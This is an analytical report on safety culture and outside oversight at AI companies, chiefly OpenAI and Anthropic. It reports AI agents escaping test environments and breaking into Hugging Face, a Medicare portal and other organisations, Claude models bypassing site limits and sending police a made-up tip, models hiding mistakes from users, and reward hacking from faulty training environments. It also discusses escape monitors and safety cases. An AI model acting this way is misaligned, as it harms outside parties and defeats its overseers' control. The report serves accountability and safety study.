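Outsiders rarely see what happens when someone at an AI company raises a concern. The public record consists mostly of resignations, leaks, posts by staff and the companies' own reports. Since July 2026 it has also included a series of incidents with known dates, which give some idea of how long a company takes to notice a problem and report it. Most of the record concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

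### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. A pledge like this is easier to check than a statement of values, because researchers need computing power for their experiments and a company can count how much they get. But the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total.

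The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share of computing power. If that is right, OpenAI had recognized the hazard and hired people to work on it, but they lost out to products in the competition for resources.

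The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI dropped the terms. But the threat alone may have kept former staff quiet, so their earlier silence is poor evidence that they had no complaints.

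In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

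They had some reason to be careful. In April, OpenAI had reportedly fired two researchers for leaking information (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, disputed the accusation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*).

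### Who noticed, and how long it took

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI announced this finding on 21 July.

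OpenAI then let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Anthropic reacted to OpenAI's disclosure within two days by searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the search found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. In September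 Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. By then its search had covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Anthropic also disclosed on 9 October that Claude had submitted real forms it should not have and had worked around restrictions on websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact minimal and says the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. In one case, a Claude model working through practice tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's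 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police had treated the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

The table lists these incidents, all from 2026, and an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | Whom it told, and when |
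|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | The public, 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | The Australian government, 10 September |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | The organisations, 27 July; the public, 30 July |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | After the first search | The public, 9 September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | The police, week of 5 October |

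Anthropic was slow to notice its incidents but fairly quick to report them. It took about three months to find the earliest of the three break-ins, then three days to start telling the organisations affected. OpenAI's reporting record is more mixed. It took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within a day of tracing it, but waited between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, depending on when in August it found out.

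OpenAI chose not to disclose another case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Company officials knew, but the public learned of it from Reuters in early September. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, which carries a Reuters report, gives OpenAI's explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

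That may have been a sensible way to decide what to report publicly, but it is also close to how NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. The next time agents took over someone else's site, it might have seemed even more ordinary. According to the same report, OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders disclosed them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages.

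On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, such as hiding mistakes from users. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them. OpenAI published the newest case 38 days after discovering it, and at least two others after 114 days.

### Why nobody was looking

Both companies had been monitoring their models, but mostly in other settings. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on the training and internal use of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring its internal agents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work missed evaluations. The company had usually checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over.

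The oversight is understandable, since a test with made-up targets looks harmless, but high-reliability organisations train people to question that kind of assumption. A company also knows least about what a new model can do when it is testing the model's safety, and Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it builds into its products.

Anthropic found that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for 11 months, starting in May 2025, on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The lapse covered about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. A later search flagged 1,197 exchanges, most of them from Anthropic's own staff or deliberate testing. Human reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clear case of misuse.

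Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while its bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats. In the report, the company rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low". Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company now calls this risk low but not negligible. The first rating could have been sincere and still wrong. Anthropic also concluded that there was an increased chance of other similar problems it doesn't yet know about.

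Anthropic also reported in its August account that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. Models learn partly by trial and error in these environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks, and a badly built one can reward a model for cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use.

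In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults. To test the effects of such faults, it later trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model would attack outside companies to complete a task, while Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the summer's break-ins. This is the company's own hypothesis, tested in simulations, but accidents commonly begin with a backlog of inspections.

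### What the companies changed

Anthropic changed its explanation as well as its procedures. On 30 July, it said that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had mistaken their environment for a simulation. A month later, it still blamed its security but also identified two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. This revision suggests that protecting its product was not the company's only aim.

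It also built a monitor that can stop a test when a model tries to leave its environment, and set rules for outside testing partners. It paused outside hacking tests and restarted them under the new rules, but the false police tip came from a much more routine kind of test. After the tip, it cut live internet access for all internal evaluations. So far, each correction has extended only slightly beyond the kind of work where the last problem appeared.

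OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, and said this was not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said that work that fell short of the new requirements had to stop until it met them, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI also said it would move safety research to the approved systems first.

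OpenAI now monitors all its advanced training runs and evaluations. In a replay of records from the July attack, the new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI built the system knowing what that attack looked like, so the replay was an easy test. Better evidence comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

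OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after that incident, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Monitoring requires 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

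In September, OpenAI gave every employee a way to flag a suspected incident to its safety teams. It will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. The Medicare intrusion involved another organisation, so the deadlines might not have applied to it.

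OpenAI published a fuller set of requirements on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Training environments for OpenAI's most advanced models no longer have live internet access, and teams must prepare safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ITHome reports that the company accepts this will slow its releases. OpenAI also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

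These are substantial changes on paper, and some of them took OpenAI time and money. But Boeing also had safety staff and procedures, and they did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it and whether they ever do, and OpenAI's process is too new to have a record on either.

### Open dissent and three dismissals

Staff now criticise their employers far more openly than in 2024. In September 2026, Mikita Balesni posted under his own name that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes both posts. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and attacked its safety practices,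 several colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his concerns.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers with real power over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of these researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomes debate but bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology.

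Researchers' influence on political donations is a poor guide to their influence on what the company builds. A more relevant case is OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Engineers at Morton Thiokol failed to get a similar delay before *Challenger*'s last launch. But the model also often ignored instructions, which customers would have disliked, and OpenAI launched a much cheaper model the next day. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons for the delay, so we can learn little from the decision about what it does when the two conflict.

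Three days after announcing the delay, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking OpenAI's intellectual property.

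OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Free Press Journal, reported that the dismissals arose from a leak investigation. A September article had described a new OpenAI design that makes a model's reasoning less visible to people, and the company suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

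Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have shared confidential details because they thought outside experts needed them to judge a danger. A company has legitimate reasons to keep its designs from competitors, and few employers would tolerate secret messages about them. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that OpenAI gave each of the three a different and weak reason in simultaneous meetings. He thought this made the stated reasons look like pretexts. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the question.

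The dismissals' effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. If a workplace punishes recklessness and forgives honest mistakes, staff need to be able to tell the two apart. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but an employee who has to talk to METR next month cannot tell from the public statements what Korbak did wrong.

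Staff also can't object to what they don't know about. Wiblin gives the example of a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately, which would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later conceded that the company could have handled this better. Wiblin still thinks employee pressure has worked remarkably well given how little effort has gone into it, because companies fear losing staff who are hard to replace. If he is right, researchers are free to speak partly because they are scarce, and that freedom could shrink when they become easier to replace.

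### Fears about unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in November, reported on debates at OpenAI and Anthropic about models that neither company had released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who knew what a release could lead to said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

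OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right about internal use, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test that involved no customers. A company that kept its best models to itself would expose fewer people to them, but it would also give outsiders less chance to find their faults.

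Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. Its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, according to former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Five years later, Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

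Growth alone could explain some of the strain. Most early employees were already worried about AI, and a company can't recruit thousands of engineers from such a small group. The listing adds shareholders who may want faster releases, though Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It is too early to know what the listing has changed, since Nolan's article appeared nine days after trading began.

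### How far to trust the record

Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story but a small sample of two companies this size. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, they would be only about one in 200 employees. People who resign in protest or talk to reporters are probably more alarmed than their colleagues, and reporters have little reason to write about problems that a team raised and quickly fixed. Some critics also have their own positions to promote. Steven Adler, for example, a former OpenAI researcher who told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed", co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

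Other biases make the companies look better than they are. An employee who speaks out may lose a very well-paid job, and one who owns shares has a reason not to publicise faults that would lower the share price. The companies choose which incidents to publish, and any incidents that go undetected are never published. Safety researchers in other industries would survey all staff, including those who are content and those who are afraid to speak out. There appears to be no published safety climate survey of any leading AI developer.

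With those limits in mind, the record supports two different readings. The favourable one is that open dissent and frequent disclosure are signs of a healthy safety culture, because an organisation with a bad culture would have been quieter. Employees attack their own companies by name, which the OpenAI staff who signed the 2024 letter did not dare to do. Anthropic searched for break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, then published what it found. Both companies have stopped profitable work to fix problems.

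The other reading is that companies keep giving in to commercial pressure despite warnings until something goes wrong in public, and that people dissent loudly because raising concerns quietly doesn't work. The Superalignment team asked for computing power and reportedly didn't get it. Anthropic kept producing training environments after its checks fell behind. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all advanced evaluations after its agents attacked another company, and it wrote criteria for reporting lesser incidents after Reuters exposed one.

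Commercial pressure can't explain every decision AI companies make. Anthropic froze its training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, months before it knew of any break-in. This is the best example in the record of a company acting on a warning before visible harm, although the only account comes from Anthropic itself. Most other reforms followed an incident that outsiders already knew about or soon would.

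The evidence of improvement is therefore strongest on whether staff dare to speak up, at least until the October dismissals, and weakest on whether a warning alone can stop work that a company badly wants to continue. A list of the concerns staff raised and what managers did about each would help decide between the readings. OpenAI's new reporting system should produce something similar, but the company has promised to publish incidents, and a concern that managers wrongly dismissed might never be recorded as one.

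### Other developers

Much less is known about other AI companies. Meta has disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes. The Standard mentions security incidents involving Google's models. Google employees have also signed open letters alongside staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this shows how managers at these companies treat people who bring them bad news.

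The best-known criticism of Elon Musk's company xAI came from safety researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, who objected in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without a report on the model's safety tests. Outsiders have heard even less from employees of Chinese developers, who may be content, afraid, or not talking to the American reporters who produced most of this record.

As with the hospital teams in Edmondson's study, a lack of reported incidents does not show that an AI company is safe. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it searched for them. Ranking AI companies by their known incidents would put OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom and favor any company that had never searched for incidents.

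## How outsiders check a company's safety practice

Outsiders can check an AI company's safety practice in four main ways. They can rate companies on public evidence, audit them from the inside, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and pass laws that force companies to disclose more. All four depend partly on information the company controls.

### Rating companies on public evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its July 2026 index, staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, such as test results and whistleblowing policies. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so one might mark a company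 down heavily for military work while another barely counted it.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

An outside rating can reflect only what a company has published or what somebody else has exposed. The institute put OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company tested for a wide range of dangers and used several outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Claude models had already broken into other organisations by then, but Anthropic hadn't noticed, so no reviewer could have known about it.

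The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that its method may undervalue safety culture. Its closest measure of culture is a comparison between a company's whistleblowing policy and what happened to people who spoke up. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. They were harshest on Meta, which had enforced an agreement forbidding criticism of the company. They knew of no whistleblowing cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and disagreed about how to interpret that.

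Still, a rating needs nobody's permission. xAI didn't return the questionnaire this time, and the reviewers graded it anyway.

### Scoring written promises

Outsiders can also score what companies have promised. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to identify and handle catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each document from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments ("we will") higher scores than tentative ones ("we may consider").

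In a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal without inventing anything. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

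Two of the criteria concern culture. On one of them, "risk culture", eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia scored 75% because it promised to make risk part of engineers' daily work and to hold regular safety drills. xAI scored 50%, partly for saying that it might survey its employees. The survey would ask for their views on future developments in AI, not whether they felt able to raise a concern.

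Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for "speak-up culture". Both promised to let people report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic also promised to protect those who did. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to protect whistleblowers, but the Future of Life Institute later gave it a failing grade for governance and accountability. The two judgements are consistent because the institute's grade also covers the company's structure and record.

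Stelling and colleagues accept that their scoring method can overrate a company that documents good safety practices but doesn't follow them, and underrate one that follows good practices but documents them poorly. If a garage were scored on a notice saying that anyone may stop a repair, it would get the same score whether an apprentice stopped one every month or the last person who tried lost his job. They say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without an independent audit.

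### What a staff survey would add

Nuclear operators include apprentices when they assess safety culture. A typical assessment starts with an anonymous questionnaire, then uses interviews, group discussions and observation of people at work to find the reasons for the answers. Assessors also compare the answers with the company's documents.

An AI company could ask staff whether they agree with statements such as "I could delay a release if I found a serious problem" and "My manager acted on the last concern I raised". The answers would show whether staff feel able to raise concerns and think anyone listens, which can't be learned from a safety framework.

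As with Edmondson's hospital wards, the company would need results for each team as well as a company-wide average. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and 40 of them test new models for danger. If 90% of the other staff feel able to raise concerns but only 30% of the testers do, the company's overall figure is still 89.5%.

Staff surveys have weaknesses too. Employees who own shares have a reason to give flattering answers, and members of a small team may doubt that their answers are anonymous. If the results affected a public ranking, managers might also coach their staff. An outside body could reduce these problems by running the survey, keeping the questions the same each year and publishing the response rate. Even then, a survey would be better at finding a frightened team than at predicting an accident, because the link between safety climate and later injuries in other industries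 is modest.

### Audits

In an audit, an independent party with access to confidential information examines a company's safety claims and practice. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by researchers from more than 20 organisations, describes four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Cost |
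|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Parts of the model's internals, safety cases and decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
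| 3. High | Several years | Every model, and decisions as the company makes them | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second level soon for the most advanced ones. Auditors can already work at the first level. In January 2026, the proposal described the third level as very difficult at best and the fourth as not yet feasible.

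An audit can be right about the product it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer has many versions of its models, including some that only its staff use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed them. Companies also change their products often. An auditor might approve a chatbot days before the company gives it access to users' email. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that an audit's conclusions expire when the system changes in a way that matters.

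OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. An audit before public release would have come too late to prevent harm during that internal use.

Auditors need several kinds of access. They have to test a model without its filters to learn what it could do if the filters failed. They can look for a secret training run by comparing the computing power a company has with the amount its records account for. Incident reports and meeting notes give a written account of how managers made a decision, and interviews may reveal that it happened differently.

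Companies reasonably fear that auditors will leak their secrets. Firms considering a merger face the same problem and sometimes let a small, separate team see confidential files under strict rules. An AI company could likewise have auditors work at its offices and on its devices. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its secrets from the other, though so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

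### Who pays the auditor

The company being audited usually pays the auditor. The fee mustn't depend on the result, but *Frontier AI Auditing* considers this safeguard insufficient. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Some other professions treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15% of the firm's fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit with so few frontier developers, since even a firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

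Somebody other than the company could choose and pay its auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, but AI auditors and pollution auditors have much the same incentives.

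In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see decisions as managers make them, instead of reconstructing them during a visit. METR's staff and the Redwood contractor had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to adopt the company's views, a familiar worry about bank examiners.

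The value of embedding evaluators depends on the terms, above all on whether they can publish bad news without permission. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment to this. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of its main contact with METR probably made this harder.

### A safety case in outline

OpenAI has called for developers to make a safety case before they train a frontier model. In an AI safety case, developers usually argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

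Suppose a company wants to test how well a new agent can hack. It can't argue that the agent is incapable of hacking, so it has to rely on the other two arguments. A very short version of the case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Example | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The test won't harm any outside system | Does this cover every partner who runs the test? |
| First safeguard | The agent has no route to the internet, and attackers hired by the company failed to find one | Is the real test set up in the same way? |
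| Second safeguard | A monitor stops any agent that escapes, and it caught 30 out of 30 staged escapes | Did the staged escapes resemble what a capable agent would try? |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent stayed within its limits in earlier tests | Did it recognise that they were tests? |
| Withdrawal | The case lapses if the model or the network changes | Who has to notice, and can they stop the test? |

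A written safety argument is easier to challenge. If the monitor catches 30 escapes out of 30, the rule of three shows only that it probably misses fewer than one in ten. If an agent escapes in one run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one escape in ten, harm could follow in one run out of 10,000. But this estimate assumes that the containment and the monitor fail independently. If both rely on the same mistaken list of permitted addresses, the monitor may ignore every escape that the list allows and so add almost no protection.

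The first question in the table applies to a real case, in which a misunderstanding with an outside partner left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. A safety case might not have prevented this, but it would have required someone to write down that the tests were offline, and a reviewer could then have asked how that person knew.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

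The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in accounts of what went wrong. Analysts remove the names, warn anyone who can fix the hazard, and put the reports in a public database. Someone who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

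As with hospital errors, the number of reports can't show how safe flying is. The scheme is useful because of what the reports contain.

AI companies appear to have no equivalent of the confidential incident reporting system that pilots use. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, which is some evidence that such a system would help. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same routes. Only a handful of companies could have submitted a report about a thousand agents escaping from a test. Whoever collected the reports would have to remove more detail, which would make them less useful to other developers.

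Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* reviewed the latest 300 entries in one of them, the AI Incident Database, and found serious harms as well as incidents involving self-driving taxis and a machine-learning book with invented citations. Counting such entries would be a poor way to measure the safety of frontier models.

Agreed categories would help outsiders check a company's safety practice. The OECD separates AI "incidents", which cause harm, from "hazards", which could plausibly have done so. A near miss is a hazard in this sense. Journalists seldom hear about near misses, so a database built from the news will leave out many events of the kind that aviation learns from.

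### What the law requires

Governments can compel companies to provide some of this information. These were the main rules and proposals at the start of December 2026:

| Measure | What it asks of large developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
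| Illinois's SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Assess risks, report serious incidents, promote a healthy risk culture | Voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with EU law |
| White House accord | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026; not enforceable |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish reports, accept independent audits, report incidents | Before the House; sponsors are rewriting it |

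California's law protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to someone at the company who can deal with it. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

A company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow, mostly covering events that kill or injure people and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injured nobody would often not count, so the law requires companies to report few of the near misses that a scheme like aviation's is meant to catch.

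California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, which has revenue of $500 million. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" something, so the fines could encourage vaguer promises. Published scores encourage more precise promises, because they penalise vague wording.

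The EU's code comes closest to regulating culture. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the company's framework to staff, reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, so a company can sign the code without running a survey, and a company that runs one doesn't have to publish the results.

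### The dispute over state laws

A federal law could replace much of this. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original text would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text isn't out yet.

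In October, Politico reported on a draft law that Anthropic had circulated privately. The draft would require safety frameworks, incident reports and regular assessments by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, and it would override state rules on the same subjects. Developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers this restriction on fees insufficient on its own.

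Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

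Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the draft would make a weak law. Whether it would is a fair question, since Illinois has already committed to annual audits and a federal law with easier terms would undo them.

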